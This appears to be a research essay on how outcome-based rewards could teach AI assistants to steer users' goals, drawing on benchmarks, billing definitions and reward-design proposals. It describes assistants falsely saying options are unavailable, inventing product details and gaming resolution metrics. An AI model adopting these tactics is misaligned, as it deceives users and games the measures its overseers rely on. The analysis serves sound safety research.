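Epistemic integrity rules out claiming that no nonstop flight exists when one does. It may not rule out one-sided praise of a stopover. Even if every sentence is true, the user could conclude that the assistant has looked for a nonstop and found none. To catch this, a developer would have to measure what users come to believe, which is harder than checking what the assistant said.

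Most of the 28% who lost a nonstop flight would presumably object if they found out, so reflective endorsement seems like a suitable test for them, but usually nobody tells them. The test also fails for Bob, because he sincerely approves of the conspiracy theories by the end. A delayed satisfaction rating would have the same weakness.

Bounded influence limits the size of the change from a baseline, which here is the assistant that searches first. Compared with that baseline, the share of users who end up accepting a stop rises from 42% to 70%, and the extra 28 percentage points are exactly the users who lost a nonstop. This is the most useful of the three here, but only because the baseline assistant already behaves well. A limit on the size of the change can't replace judgement about its cause, since it would also stop an assistant from telling every user that the airline had cancelled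 its nonstops.

Kanwal and Tran offer a framework but no experiments. They leave open how to measure preferences, how much change to allow and which baseline to use, and acknowledge that these choices involve value judgements. A baseline of no intervention, for example, would make little sense for a teacher or for someone trying to overcome an addiction.

Suppose a one-stop flight were no easier to book than a nonstop. An honest assistant would still mention the one-stop after a failed search for a nonstop, because the user might want it, but an assistant that had learned to steer users toward easier bookings would no longer have a reason to bring it up first.

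### Why simulated users with fixed goals hide the problem

Most training on task success avoids goal steering because the simulated user's goal can't change. τ-bench (Yao et al.) accepts only one final database state per task, so an assistant that talks the simulated customer into a different outcome scores 0.

The same design makes it hard to detect an assistant that steers users toward a different goal. A simulated user who follows the script will usually refuse, so the attempt adds little more than a message to the conversation. If the simulated user gives in, the result looks like any other wrong booking. An assistant that had already learned to steer users this way, for instance from satisfaction ratings, could therefore keep doing it through this training and still score well on the benchmark.

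Some simulated users change their minds, but usually according to a script. *Guided Dialog Policy Learning* (2019) uses a collection of booking dialogues in which some users start with a "failed" goal and end with a "real" one. The simulator draws both goals before the conversation starts. If the user then switches regardless of what the assistant says, the final goal is uninfluenceable in Armstrong and colleagues' sense. *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction* (2026) trains assistants on τ-bench's tasks and allows its simulated user to discover a different need, but its instructions describe this as rare.

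Rewarding a fallback goal is also safe if the designers have already established that the user needs it. Mei Davis, a simulated customer in τ-bench, can have a return or an exchange but not both. τ-bench compares the final database with an expected one in which she gets the option that saves her more money, so an assistant can't earn the reward by persuading her to take the other.

An assistant can steer the user toward an easier goal when its own statements trigger the change. *Neural User Simulation for Corpus-based Policy Optimisation for Spoken Dialogue Systems* (2018) describes a user who wants an Eritrean restaurant in the south of the city and switches to Spanish food because there isn't one. When the simulator trains a dialogue system, it updates the user's goal whenever the system says that it can't help. This is realistic, and it is harmless if the system can say so only when the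 database has no match. But a language model can say "I'm afraid there's nothing available" at any time, and the simulated user doesn't see the search results. If success then means meeting the updated goal, the model can turn a hard task into an easy one by falsely saying that nothing is available.

### Full credit for a fallback

*ACCORD* (2026), a benchmark from August 2026, is a good test of this concern because it was built to include changing preferences. It has 100 shopping scenarios and 100 travel scenarios, each with a simulated user. The outcome score is mostly the average, over the user's preferences, of how well the purchase or booking meets each one. There are four kinds of preference:

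| Kind of preference | When the user reveals it | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Firm but unstated, such as a shoe size | When the assistant asks | 1 if met, 0 if not |
| Flexible | The user admits to flexibility once the assistant reports difficulty | 1 if met, partial credit if not |
| Unachievable, such as a flavour that is out of stock | The user reveals a fallback once the assistant says the first choice is unavailable | 1 if the fallback is met |
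| Triggered, such as a feature the user hadn't heard of | When the assistant mentions it | 1 if met, 0 if not |

In one scenario, a user wants strawberry protein powder and will settle for vanilla. Vanilla gets full credit because the designers made sure strawberry was unavailable. This solves the problem in the flight example, where scoring against the initial goal gave no credit for an honest fallback.

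If the benchmark's score were used as a training reward, it would not distinguish bluffing from honesty. The user offers the fallback when the assistant says strawberry is unavailable, whether or not the assistant has checked. Strawberry is never available in that scenario, so a bluff and an honest report lead to the same reply and the same score. If the assistant bluffs about a firm preference that it could have met, the user has no fallback to offer and the assistant gains nothing. Bluffing is therefore rewarded only when the claim happens to be true.

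Real users also have a second choice when their first is in stock. An assistant that had learned to say "unavailable" before searching would get many of them to settle for vanilla when strawberry was in stock, just as 28% of the flight users lost a nonstop flight. *ACCORD*'s flexible preferences carry less of this risk, because partial credit still gives the assistant a reason to look for the user's first choice.

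In *ACCORD*'s example of a triggered preference, a runner who has never heard of carbon-fibre plates wants them after the assistant shows a shoe that has them. Prompting a wish this way can be helpful or pushy. *ACCORD* fixes the list of preferences in advance, so the assistant can reveal a wish on the list but can't add one. If it could add one, it could raise the average by talking the user into wanting features that a product already has. For example, a shoe that met one of the runner's two wishes would score 0.5, and persuading the runner to want another feature that the shoe already had would raise the score to 0.67.

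The simulated users were also fairly easy to lead. In tests of the travel simulator, GPT-5.1, as the simulated user, failed to object about 22% of the time when the assistant described an option that contradicted a preference the user had already stated. The score still counts the contradiction as a failure, but a score based on what the user finally accepted would not.

*ACCORD* only tests assistants and doesn't train them, so it provides no evidence that this happens. Failing to find fallbacks is a bigger problem for current models than abusing them. The best of the five tested, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored 0.61 on unachievable travel preferences and 0.88 on firm ones when told only to reason before acting. *ACCORD* concludes that better prompts aren't enough and calls for training, at which point the gap in its scoring would begin to matter.

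### What experiments have found so far

No published experiment seems to show a language model learning to steer users' goals when trained purely on task success, although a small study would be easy to miss. Williams and colleagues' assistant talked users out of bookings, but it was trained on ratings.

The nearest case with a success reward is in *LOGIGEN* (2026), which trains customer-service assistants by comparing the final database with a target. In one experiment, two copies of a model were trained with the same simulated user, DeepSeek-V3.2, whose replies were nearly deterministic for one copy and varied for the other. The copy with the predictable user received higher rewards in training, and its score stayed high when tested with that user. But when GPT-4.1 played the user, that copy's score on retail tasks peaked after 600 to 700 training steps and then fell sharply, while the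 other copy's held steady or improved.

*LOGIGEN* concludes that the assistant had learned to exploit its simulated user, for example with wording that drew out extra hints or more favourable replies. The scores would look much the same if it had merely come to depend on one user's way of writing, so they don't show which happened. In either case, the assistant couldn't gain by changing the goal, because the target database was fixed. The experiment suggests that a success reward, even without a rating, can teach an assistant habits that work on one particular user.

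Robotics researchers have shown more directly that rewards for outcomes can teach machines to influence people, mostly because they were trying to build machines that do this. *Learning Latent Representations to Influence Multi-Agent Interaction* (2020) explains that an agent that maximises its reward over repeated encounters has a natural incentive to influence its partner's strategy. For example, an autonomous car could lead a human driver to form a habit that makes the driver easier to slow down. *Learning to Influence Human Behavior with Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) trains an agent to guide a human partner towards behaviour that earns the agent more reward. These systems change how people act, which is different from changing what they want.

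In *RILI* (2022), a robot passed blocks to people building towers and received a reward that depended on the finished tower. The robot had already practised with several types of simulated partner, and within 35 interactions it learned to pass the blocks in ways that led people to build the tower it was rewarded for. This is close to goal steering, except that few people care much which tower they build.

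*Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy* (2017) comes closest, because its robot changes the user's goal on purpose. A person steers a robot arm towards one of two bottles on a table. If they pick the bottle that the robot can't grasp securely, the robot estimates how willing they are to switch to the other one, and resists their steering if they seem willing enough. The designers included a penalty for disagreement so that users would keep trusting the robot. The influence is probably legitimate here, since the person wants a clear table and the first bottle would probably have fallen. But the robot would resist in the same way if it chose the best goal only by what was easiest for itself.

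A direct test with language models would be fairly simple. It needs simulated users who can be talked into a fallback, a check that accepts whatever they finally agree to, and a record of whether their first choice was available. Researchers could then train one assistant with no penalty for searching and another with a small penalty for each search, and count how many users accept a fallback when their first choice was available. *ACCORD* already has most of these parts, and would only need to give its users fallbacks for preferences the assistant can meet.

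## Outcomes that are the user's own decision

Many companies already record what people finally agree to, such as a shop's sales, a charity's donations, an airline's bookings or a help desk's closed tickets. These records are attractive as task success rewards because a program can look them up without asking anyone's opinion. However, each outcome is a decision by the user, which depends on what the user believes and wants.

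A repaired program passes its tests whatever the user thinks of it, while a pair of shoes sells only if the customer expects them to be worth the money. Let b again be the customer's beliefs, and g what they want. Then roughly

sale = 1 if the value the customer expects, given b and g, exceeds the price, and 0 otherwise

An assistant can make a sale more likely by finding better shoes or describing them clearly. It can also exaggerate, which changes b, or convince the customer that they need a feature these shoes have, which changes g. The sales record looks the same in every case. A purchase shares this problem with a rating given right after the conversation, although people are probably more careful with their money than with a thumbs up.

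Rewarding a system for making a booking is therefore different from rewarding it for making the booking the user wanted. The first reward needs only the airline's database, while the second, S(w, g), depends on the user's goal. But people seldom book a flight they haven't agreed to, so counting bookings gives nearly the same score as checking them against the user's final goal, and it creates the same incentive to steer the user. Counting bookings also gives no credit for correctly telling a customer that nothing available would suit them.

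### Training to win sales, votes and clicks

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to win over an audience. The models wrote sales pitches from Amazon product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. GPT-4o-mini simulated an audience of 20 people with different personalities, each of whom read two competing messages and picked one. The simpler of two training methods taught the model to imitate the messages that most of the audience picked, along with the reasoning behind them. The other, called text feedback, also taught it to predict what each person thought of the messages.

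GPT-4o then checked the models' messages against the source material and flagged deceptive ones, which were those containing misrepresentation in the sales task or disinformation in the other two tasks. The table shows the results for text feedback. An untrained model competing against itself would win 50% of comparisons.

| Task and model | Comparisons won against the untrained model | Deceptive messages before training | Deceptive messages after training |
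|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.78% | 5.53% |

Deception increased in five of the six cases, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. In its pitch for a Garmin watch case, the untrained model didn't mention the material. After the simpler training, the model praised the case's "high-quality materials", and after text feedback it described soft, flexible silicone, which wasn't in the product description.

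The effect is less dramatic than the paper's summary suggests. El and Zou pair a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two numbers come from different training methods. With the simpler method, Llama gained 6.3 percentage points and its misleading pitches became 5.7% more common. With text feedback, the figures were 5.9 points and 14.0%. The election figures in the summary come from different models. The 14.0% rise amounts to about three more misleading pitches per thousand, while Llama won 59 more comparisons per thousand than an even split. False claims can therefore explain only a small part of its success. The rest must have come from other changes in the writing, some of which may have been honest. Qwen's social media posts are more worrying, with 31 more deceptive posts per thousand and 75 more wins.

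When asked which product description would make them more likely to buy, real people also chose the trained Llama's over the untrained model's in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%). But nobody in the experiment received a product, so an invented detail, such as a silicone case, could make a description more appealing with no risk that a buyer would discover it was false.

Meta has trained a model on people's actual choices. Its advertising tool suggests variations on an advertiser's text, and the advertiser decides which to use. Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, trained a reward model on past ads that differed only in their text to predict which version got more clicks per view. They then trained a version of Llama 2 to write text that the reward model scored highly, with a penalty for length.

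Meta tested the resulting model for ten weeks in 2024 on 34,849 American advertisers, who received either the new model or one trained only to imitate good examples. The new model raised the click rate by 6.7%, from about 3.1% to 3.3%, though given the margin of error the increase could be anywhere from about 0.7% to 13%. Advertisers with the new model also created 18.5% more variations of their ads, which suggests that they liked its proposals.

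A click is even further from the user's interests than a purchase, because people click before they see what is on offer. Jiang and colleagues at Meta acknowledge that they use clicks as a stand-in for purchases, which are too rare to give a clear signal. Their main results cover clicks, views and the number of ads, so they don't show whether the extra visitors bought anything or whether the new text described the products accurately. The advertiser's approval is some protection, since a business may reject a false claim about its own product, though it is less likely to do so if the claim is flattering.

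### Persuasion as the task

Some training environments make the change in the user's mind the explicit goal. Qian, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *UserRL*, built eight environments at Salesforce for training assistants with simulated users. In one of them, PersuadeGym, the user begins by strongly agreeing with a controversial statement and the assistant argues against it. There are seven levels of agreement, and

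reward = levels moved towards "Strongly Disagree" / 6

An argument that moves the user from "Strongly Agree" to "Neutral" therefore earns 0.5, regardless of whether the statement or the assistant's arguments are true. The simulated user has instructions to point out logical fallacies and to change its mind only for compelling evidence, which should discourage the crudest tricks. But it can't look anything up, so an invented statistic may persuade it as well as a real one.

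The 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model scored 0.40 on PersuadeGym before training and between 0.45 and 0.58 after, depending on which of four reward variants it was trained with. A score of 0.58 means the user moves about three and a half levels, to just past neutral. The test has only 42 statements, so the differences between the variants may not mean much.

The same training run included TravelGym, where the assistant has to find out a traveller's preferences and gets credit for choosing options that match them. So the same assistant learned to discover users' wishes in one environment and overcome their opinions in another. A model could probably learn to distinguish the two tasks, since they look different. Qian and colleagues didn't test whether it does so with a hesitant customer, who resembles the users in both. Researchers still use the suite to evaluate "user-centric" agents, as in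 *EAU* (2026). *ToMAP* (2025) also trains a persuader, rewarding each argument by how much it shifts the other party's agreement with a claim.

Donations are a more concrete measure of persuasion. In *Can Large Language Models Extend Their Agentic Capabilities to Goal Pursuit*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) had two models try to persuade simulated people to give part of a $2 payment to Save the Children. Without training the models, they had them send each message as a tool call and keep their earlier reasoning. This raised the average donation from $0.68 to $0.76 for one model and by 3.7% for the other.

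The amounts depended on how the assistant opened. A conversation ends at the first definite decision to donate, so a small sum that the assistant suggests as a starting point can become the final donation. Chen and colleagues looked at 88 simulated people to whom one model had opened by suggesting less than $1 in an ordinary conversation but not in one using the new method. These people gave $0.21 more on average under the new method. The comparison isn't controlled, because the two methods also differed in other ways. Still, it would be odd to treat either amount as what the person had wanted to give all along.

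The same study scores bargaining by how far the buyer gets the price below the midpoint between the two sides' targets. If the buyer hopes for $80 and the seller for $100, a price of $85 scores 0.5 and a price of $80 scores 1. Every gain for the buyer is a loss for the simulated seller. This is normal in bargaining, but it is a strange thing to reward in an assistant meant to serve the person it talks to. Chen and colleagues caution that reaching the goal doesn't show that everyone in the conversation benefits.

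In *Cognitive World Model for Progressive BDI/E Trajectory Evaluation of Conversational Agents*, Ma, Guo and colleagues (2026) also score the user's state of mind during the conversation. After each message, their simulated user reports its beliefs, desires, intentions and emotions, with scores for how well these fit the conversation's purpose. In a conversation about a donation, more charitable desires and more committed intentions score higher. A language model then decides whether the outcome was good, based on the donation decision in persuasion tasks and on whether the user accepted the recommendation in recommendation tasks.

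This method for evaluating assistants is useful for seeing how a conversation changes people. Using it as a training reward would be risky, because it would directly reward the assistant for changing what the user wants, even if the user never donated anything.

### When a help desk counts a problem as solved

When a company closes a support ticket, it usually can't see whether the problem was fixed, for example whether the customer's router works again. It looks instead at what the customer does next, and most customers do nothing. Several companies now charge for their AI agents per resolved conversation, so they have had to define exactly how to count a conversation when the customer stops replying.

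Intercom charges $0.99 for each conversation that its agent, Fin, resolves. As Sher explains in *Fin AI Agent outcomes*, a conversation counts as resolved if the customer confirms that the answer helped or leaves without asking for more help. Intercom calls the second case an assumed resolution. It therefore includes customers who leave frustrated after an answer, unless Fin detects the frustration and hands the conversation to a person. In one configuration, a conversation also counts as resolved if the customer asks for a person, Fin requests more information, and the customer stops responding.

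Salesforce charges $2. A product executive told Martin for *Complete Guide to Agentforce Pricing Options* that the company's rules require at least two turns of messages and no explicitly negative final feedback. If the customer went on to a human, they must also have left positive feedback. A text conversation that goes silent for longer than the two-hour session limit counts as resolved. When asked about a customer who closes the tab and goes to a competitor, the executive said Salesforce can't see why people leave or what they do next.

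At the launch, Salesforce promised no charge if a customer "walks away unhappy". Under the rules, this holds only if the customer says they are unhappy or asks for a human. Info-Tech Research Group's *Salesforce Is Putting Deflection-Era Customer Service on Notice* makes the same objection, that a customer who doesn't escalate may still have an unsolved problem.

Zendesk has a stricter rule for its chat agents. It waits 72 hours after the last activity and has an AI system confirm that the reply was relevant, though a relevant reply can still be wrong. In May 2026 it divided resolutions into "contained" ones, where no human had to step in, and "verified" ones, where further signals suggest that the customer got a complete and satisfactory answer. According to Zendesk's *Announcing changes to AI agent reporting* (2026), it charges only for verified resolutions, but the resolution rate on its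 dashboard now includes both kinds. If 40 of 100 conversations are verified and another 20 contained, the reported rate rises from 40% to 60% without any change in the service.

These definitions are for billing and reports, and companies that use them don't have to train on them. But Jiang and colleagues at Meta suggest using resolution rates as a reward for support agents, and even a company that only compares versions of its agent will tend to keep the one with the higher rate.

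Suppose a shop has charged a customer twice, and the assistant can't issue refunds. If the assistant passes the customer to a colleague, the conversation doesn't count as resolved. If it replies that refunds usually appear within ten days, the customer will probably thank it and leave, and all three companies' rules could count the conversation as a success. When no refund has arrived after ten days, the customer may open a new chat, where the same answer could count as a second resolution.

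Intercom counts a conversation as resolved if the customer goes silent after Fin gives an answer, but not if they go silent after it asks a clarifying question. That makes sense for billing, since a question hasn't solved anything yet. Used as a reward, this definition would favour guessing at an answer over asking what the customer meant, particularly with impatient customers. An assistant could also raise its resolution rate by making it tedious to reach a person, or by sounding so certain that nothing can be done that the customer gives up.

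### Subtracting returns and repeat contacts

These concerns may seem excessive, since most people who buy something wanted it, and most people who stop writing to a help desk have probably got their answer. Counting only the successes that users explicitly confirm would miss many real ones, because most users ignore requests for feedback. If a customer could easily have returned a product but still has it months later, that is better evidence of its value than anything they said in the chat. In the RLHS shopping study, one assistant's first ratings looked fine, but the returns showed that it was bad.

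An obvious improvement is to subtract the decisions that people reverse. Suppose 100 people ask a shop's assistant about running shoes. A candid assistant sells 30 pairs, and the buyers regret 3 of them. A pushy one sells 40, and the buyers regret 16.

| Score | Candid assistant | Pushy assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | 30 | 40 |
| Sales minus returns, if buyers return every pair they regret | 27 | 24 |
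| Sales minus returns, if they return half | 28.5 | 32 |
| Sales minus twice the returns, if they return half | 27 | 24 |

Counting sales favours the pushy assistant, and subtracting returns reverses the order, provided that enough of the unhappy buyers send their shoes back. With a penalty of k for each return and a share r of regretted pairs coming back, the candid assistant scores higher when

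30 − 3 × k × r > 40 − 16 × k × r

which means that k × r has to exceed about 0.77. A shop that knows only half of its unhappy customers return their shoes can make up for this by doubling the penalty.

Training a good assistant is harder than choosing the better of two, however. When none of the shoes would suit a customer, candid advice leads to no sale and scores 0, while selling them a pair anyway scores 1 − k × r on average. With a penalty of k = 1, the unsuitable sale scores higher unless every such customer returns the shoes. An assistant that can tell customers apart would score highest by advising the 27 who can find a suitable pair well and selling shoes to the 16 who can't. If half of the unhappy buyers return their shoes, this scores 27 + 16 × 0.5 = 35, more than either assistant in the table. To remove the incentive, k has to be at least 1/r, or 2 in this example.

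The share r also depends on the assistant. If the pushy assistant learns to recommend pairs so cheap that only a quarter of the unhappy buyers return them, it scores 40 − 2 × 4 = 32 even with the doubled penalty, and again outscores the candid one. Returns for unrelated reasons, such as damage in the post, do less harm because they affect both assistants alike and only add noise.

A repeat contact can cancel a support success, as a return cancels a sale. Intercom already cancels a resolution if the customer comes back to the same conversation for more help, even in a later billing period. A training reward would need a broader rule that also covers new chats, emails and phone calls about the same problem, and it would have to wait until a promised refund should have arrived. That rule would count the customer with the double charge as a failure, but it would still count the customer who gave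 up as a success because they never contact support again.

Other choices provide even less evidence of regret to subtract from the reward. Voters can't take back a vote, few donors ask for their money back, and a click is over in a second. Neither returns nor hindsight ratings identify customers who were talked into wanting a feature and are now pleased to have it.

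## Defining success so that the goal remains the user's

An assistant should be able to raise S(w, g) only by improving w, the state of the world. The assistant therefore must not control the goal g, though the user must still be able to change it for a good reason. There are several ways to set g, and each needs information that an ordinary booking record doesn't contain.

### Writing the goal down first

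The simplest rule is to record what the user wants before the assistant says anything and score the result against that record. If the user wanted a direct flight, the assistant then earns no reward for persuading them to accept a stopover.

Experimenters already record what people want before a conversation begins. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) asked participants how they would split a possible lottery prize of £97 between themselves and a malaria charity. They then discussed the question with ChatGPT or another person and made a final decision. The first answer was not binding, but it strongly predicted the final one. In everyday use, the nearest equivalent is the user's first message, which is easy to store.

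A first message usually leaves out how much each wish matters. In *CAVEAT* (2026), GPT-5.6-Sol shopped for users who had two equally important wishes, such as a light laptop and a long battery life. Of the products it inspected, it bought the one that was best on the wish mentioned first in 45 of 50 runs with one order and 41 of 50 with the wishes swapped. A record that only lists the two wishes can't show that either purchase was wrong.

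The assistant could ask questions to complete the record, but its choice of questions can bias what gets recorded. Li (2026), in *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel*, tested this with simulated shoppers whose preferences were fixed in advance. Each shopper was choosing between two products with different strengths. GPT-6 Sol asked one question, the shopper answered honestly, and a separate model picked a product without knowing which one was sponsored. After neutral questions, the separate model picked the sponsored product in 40% of 40 cases. When GPT-6 Sol was told to ask about the sponsored product's strength and leave out its rival's, the share rose to 70%. Merely telling GPT-6 Sol that the platform would benefit from a sale made no difference.

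Nobody in this experiment lied or changed their mind, so comparing initial and final goals would not have revealed the problem. To prevent it, the questions could come from a fixed form or from a separate system that isn't rewarded for the result.

The main drawback of a fixed record is that it leaves out what the user learns later. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) describes a person who wanted a female voice for a voice assistant and accepted a Colombian one. After having problems with it, they asked for a Mexican voice and faster speech. If the record had been fixed when they accepted the Colombian voice, the final setup would count as a failure. The simulated version of this user asked for the final setup straight away, so training with the simulated user would hide the problem.

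One solution is to record a series of goals. In *DynaRev* (2026), a test of web assistants, the user gives new instructions when the assistant reaches certain milestones. Reviewers reject any milestone that goes beyond the earlier instructions, such as one that requires a five-star hotel when the user only said "find a hotel". Developers could keep a similar log of goals in real conversations. An interface like *OnGoal* (2025), which infers a user's goals and shows when a reply contradicts one, could help users correct the log. But the log wouldn't show whether a user changed their goal because of a fact or a sales pitch. It would also go out of date because, as *Long-term Measurements* (2026) points out, people's larger goals change over months for reasons that may have nothing to do with AI.

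### Accepting a fallback only when it was needed

A less rigid rule accepts a fallback goal, but only if a check shows that the initial goal could not be met:

- if the initial goal was achievable, success = S(w, initial goal)
- if it was not, success = S(w, final goal)

In the flight example, the assistant that searches first offers a stop only when there is no nonstop, so its score is still 0.799.

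The assistant that talks users down first persuades 70% of them. Their one-stop bookings, 95% of which succeed, now count only in the 60% of cases where no nonstop existed. For the 30% who refuse, the assistant still searches for a nonstop, and finds one 40% of the time:

0.7 × 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.519

Scoring against the final goal gives this assistant 0.785, so the gap between the two assistants grows from 0.014 to 0.28, which is exactly the share of users who miss an available nonstop. Honest fallbacks keep full credit, which they would lose if only the initial goal counted.

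The rule also allows a larger penalty on searching. If the penalty is c per search, the scores are 0.799 − c and 0.519 − 0.3c, so searching first scores higher whenever c is below 0.4. With the final goal, the limit was 0.02.

The group comparison used in MUA-RL removes much of this benefit if searching carries any penalty. Suppose again that the user would accept a stop, and that half of the eight attempts search while the other half persuade. When a nonstop exists, which is 40% of the time, searching now has an advantage of +1. But when there is no nonstop and all eight bookings succeed, which also happens about 40% of the time (0.6 × 0.95^8), the penalty alone gives persuading an advantage of +1. The two effects nearly cancel. A developer who uses this rule should either remove the search penalty or stop dividing by the standard deviation.

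The rule needs a record of what was available when the user asked, and that record has to come from the airline. If it came from the assistant's own search, the assistant could make a nonstop flight look unavailable by searching badly. In a simulation, the check can be easy. Each travel booking in *ACCORD* has only about 14 options, and a program can test each one against the user's wishes. But the shop in *ACCORD* has 1.2 million products and relies on a language model to judge whether a product fits, so establishing that none fits is much harder.

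Several benchmarks from 2026 already include cases where the designers know what is available:

- *iPrefBench* (2026) expects a phone assistant to tell the user that their preferred option is unavailable, then use an acceptable alternative or stop. Some assistants substituted something else without asking.
- In *HoosierHelp* (2026), which covers social services, some users have a second acceptable location that they reveal only if asked. In one case, the assistant instead dropped the user's schedule, widened the search area and recommended the wrong service.
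- *AgentHeal* (2026) has a label for assistants that give up although an acceptable alternative was within reach.
- *AppWorld-UL* (2026) expects an assistant to report that a goal is infeasible, and then ask for a new goal or suggest one.

These benchmarks test how assistants handle fallbacks. No published study seems to have trained a language model with the availability rule.

The rule doesn't control which fallback the assistant suggests, so if there is no nonstop flight, the assistant could still steer the user to whichever one-stop flight is easiest to book. The rule also penalizes some good advice. Suppose a nonstop flight exists but lands at 2 a.m., and the user would prefer a one-stop flight after learning this. Booking the one-stop flight scores 0 because the original goal was achievable, so the assistant would score higher by not mentioning the landing time.

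### The goal the user would have had anyway

A third approach is to score the result against the goal that the user would have reached without the assistant's influence. Armstrong and colleagues show how to construct such a goal from any process for learning goals. They compare three instructions to an agent:

- Maximize the reward that someone wrote in this envelope an hour ago. The agent can't affect this.
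- Maximize the reward that will be in the envelope in an hour. The agent can write its own.
- Maximize the reward that would have been in the envelope in an hour if nobody had turned the agent on. The agent can still write in the envelope, but this doesn't change what would otherwise have been there.

To make the third instruction precise, the designers choose a default policy, which is a fixed way of behaving. They then ask what goal the learning process would have arrived at if the agent had followed it:

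P(R | environment) = sum over h of P(h | default policy, environment) × P(R | h)

Here R is a possible reward function and h is a possible history of actions and observations. The agent's real actions don't appear in the formula, so the agent can use them to learn about the goal but not to change it.

In the flight example, the default could be an assistant that searches first and reports honestly. The user's goal is then a nonstop flight if one exists, or a flight with a stop if there is no nonstop and the user would accept a stop. The two assistants score 0.799 and 0.519, the same as under the availability rule. But if the default assistant also mentions landing times, the conversation with the user who would rather avoid a 2 a.m. arrival now counts as a success.

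Armstrong and colleagues tested the construction in their grid simulation, where the agent could visit a parent before going for the banker's money (worth 10) or the doctor's stethoscope (worth 1). The default policy was to walk straight to the mother, so the right goal was whatever she would say. The table compares an ordinary agent, whose goal depended on the first parent it actually asked, with a counterfactual agent, whose goal came from the construction.

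| Parents' answers | Ordinary agent, apparent reward | Ordinary agent, by the mother's answer | Counterfactual agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother says banker, father says doctor | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both say doctor | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Both say banker or both say doctor, equally likely | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first row, the ordinary agent walks to the mother to hear an answer it could have predicted, while the counterfactual agent goes directly to the money. In the third row, the ordinary agent asks the father because he is closer and pursues the wrong goal whenever the parents disagree.

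The mother is right in this experiment only because the default policy leads to her, and the father would have been right under a different default. The construction stops the agent from choosing the goal, but the designers still have to choose the default. The counterfactual agent also had the probability of each answer, but nobody can observe what a real user would have wanted after a different conversation.

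A control group can be used to estimate how a conversation changes people's decisions on average, but not how it changed any one person's. In Maier and colleagues' study, participants who received no advice donated £30.4 on average, and those who talked to ChatGPT donated £25.8. The difference isn't statistically significant, and the true effect could plausibly be anything from a £10 decrease to a £1 increase. Individual donations also varied widely, with a standard deviation of about £24, so the control group's average is a poor guide to what any one person would have donated without advice. After talking to ChatGPT, one participant cut their intended donation by £96 and another by £73, but they might have done so anyway.

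Training needs a goal for each conversation, and this is easier to get with simulated users. A developer could have a simulated user talk to a fixed baseline assistant, record the goal the user ends up with, and score the trained assistant's attempts with the same user against that goal. One baseline conversation could serve all eight attempts in a group, though a few might be needed if the user's replies vary a lot. The goal would be only as realistic as the simulator, and simulated users such as those in *ACCORD* can be fairly easy to lead.

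A baseline without influence is also hard to find. In *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026), participants discussed dilemmas with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which had instructions not to advocate values or recommend actions. A comparison group read a fixed AI-written response instead. The conversations still temporarily shifted people's priorities towards more personal values.

### Asking the user to endorse the change

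Another option is to ask the user whether a change of goal was acceptable. Asking afterwards has the same weakness as a hindsight rating, because a user whose preferences have changed will judge by the new ones.

The test is stricter if users are told what happened before they are asked. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), participants chose an eBook from a catalogue in which a randomly selected fifth of the products were sponsored. They then chose whether to keep the book or take $1 instead, and chose again after learning about the sponsorship. According to Li's summary, an assistant that actively promoted sponsored books got many more people to choose them, but the number who preferred their book to the dollar did not decline significantly. This is some evidence against serious harm, but a book only has to be worth more than $1 to someone for them to keep it,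 so a person steered from a book they value at $10 to one they value at $8 would still keep the second book.

A user could instead say beforehand which changes they would accept. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. Her first instruction was meant for this situation, but she may have sincerely changed her mind. Asking for permission in advance therefore doesn't settle which instruction the assistant should follow.

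Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives for a system that can change a person's preferences.

| Objective | How it judges the system | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Each step by the person's preferences at that step | Often rewards influence that makes the person easier to please |
| Final reward | Every step by the person's preferences at the end | Ignores everything the person objected to earlier |
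| Initial reward | Every step by the person's preferences at the start | Can keep people from changing, or push them into a life they come to hate |
| Natural shifts reward | Each step by the preferences the person would have had by then without the system | Gives up on helping people improve their preferences, and can still reward unwanted influence |
| Constrained real-time reward | Like real-time reward, but preferences must develop as they would have without the system | Rules out helpful influence, often leaving only inaction |
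| Myopic reward | Only the immediate step, by current preferences | Can reward clickbait, and makes the system less capable |
| Privileged reward | Every step by one set of preferences chosen as correct | Somebody has to choose it, and the system may still push the person away from it |
| ParetoUD | Must be at least as good as inaction by every set of preferences the person could come to have | Often permits only inaction |

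Natural shifts reward is close to Armstrong and colleagues' construction, with inaction as the default policy. The construction alone doesn't solve one problem, which is that a goal completely out of the system's control can still be a bad one to pursue. The man who dreams of being a poet would keep his dream if the system did nothing, so the system is still rewarded for pushing him into a career he would hate.

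ParetoUD comes closest to requiring endorsement both before and after the user's preferences change. It also rejects a policy if another permitted policy scores at least as well by every set of preferences and better by at least one. This works well in the flight example, where the user initially wants only a nonstop but could come to accept a stop. Searching first scores 0.4 by the initial preferences and 0.97 by the later ones, while persuading the user to accept a stop scores 0 and 0.95. Searching first is better by both, so ParetoUD rejects persuading the user.

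This no longer works if the penalty for each search is more than 0.02, because the later preferences then favor persuading the user to settle for less, and ParetoUD permits both that and searching. ParetoUD also can't help when the two sets of preferences disagree about whether the system should act at all. It stops a system from turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist, but for the same reason it would stop a system from teaching him the piano if he disliked the idea at first.

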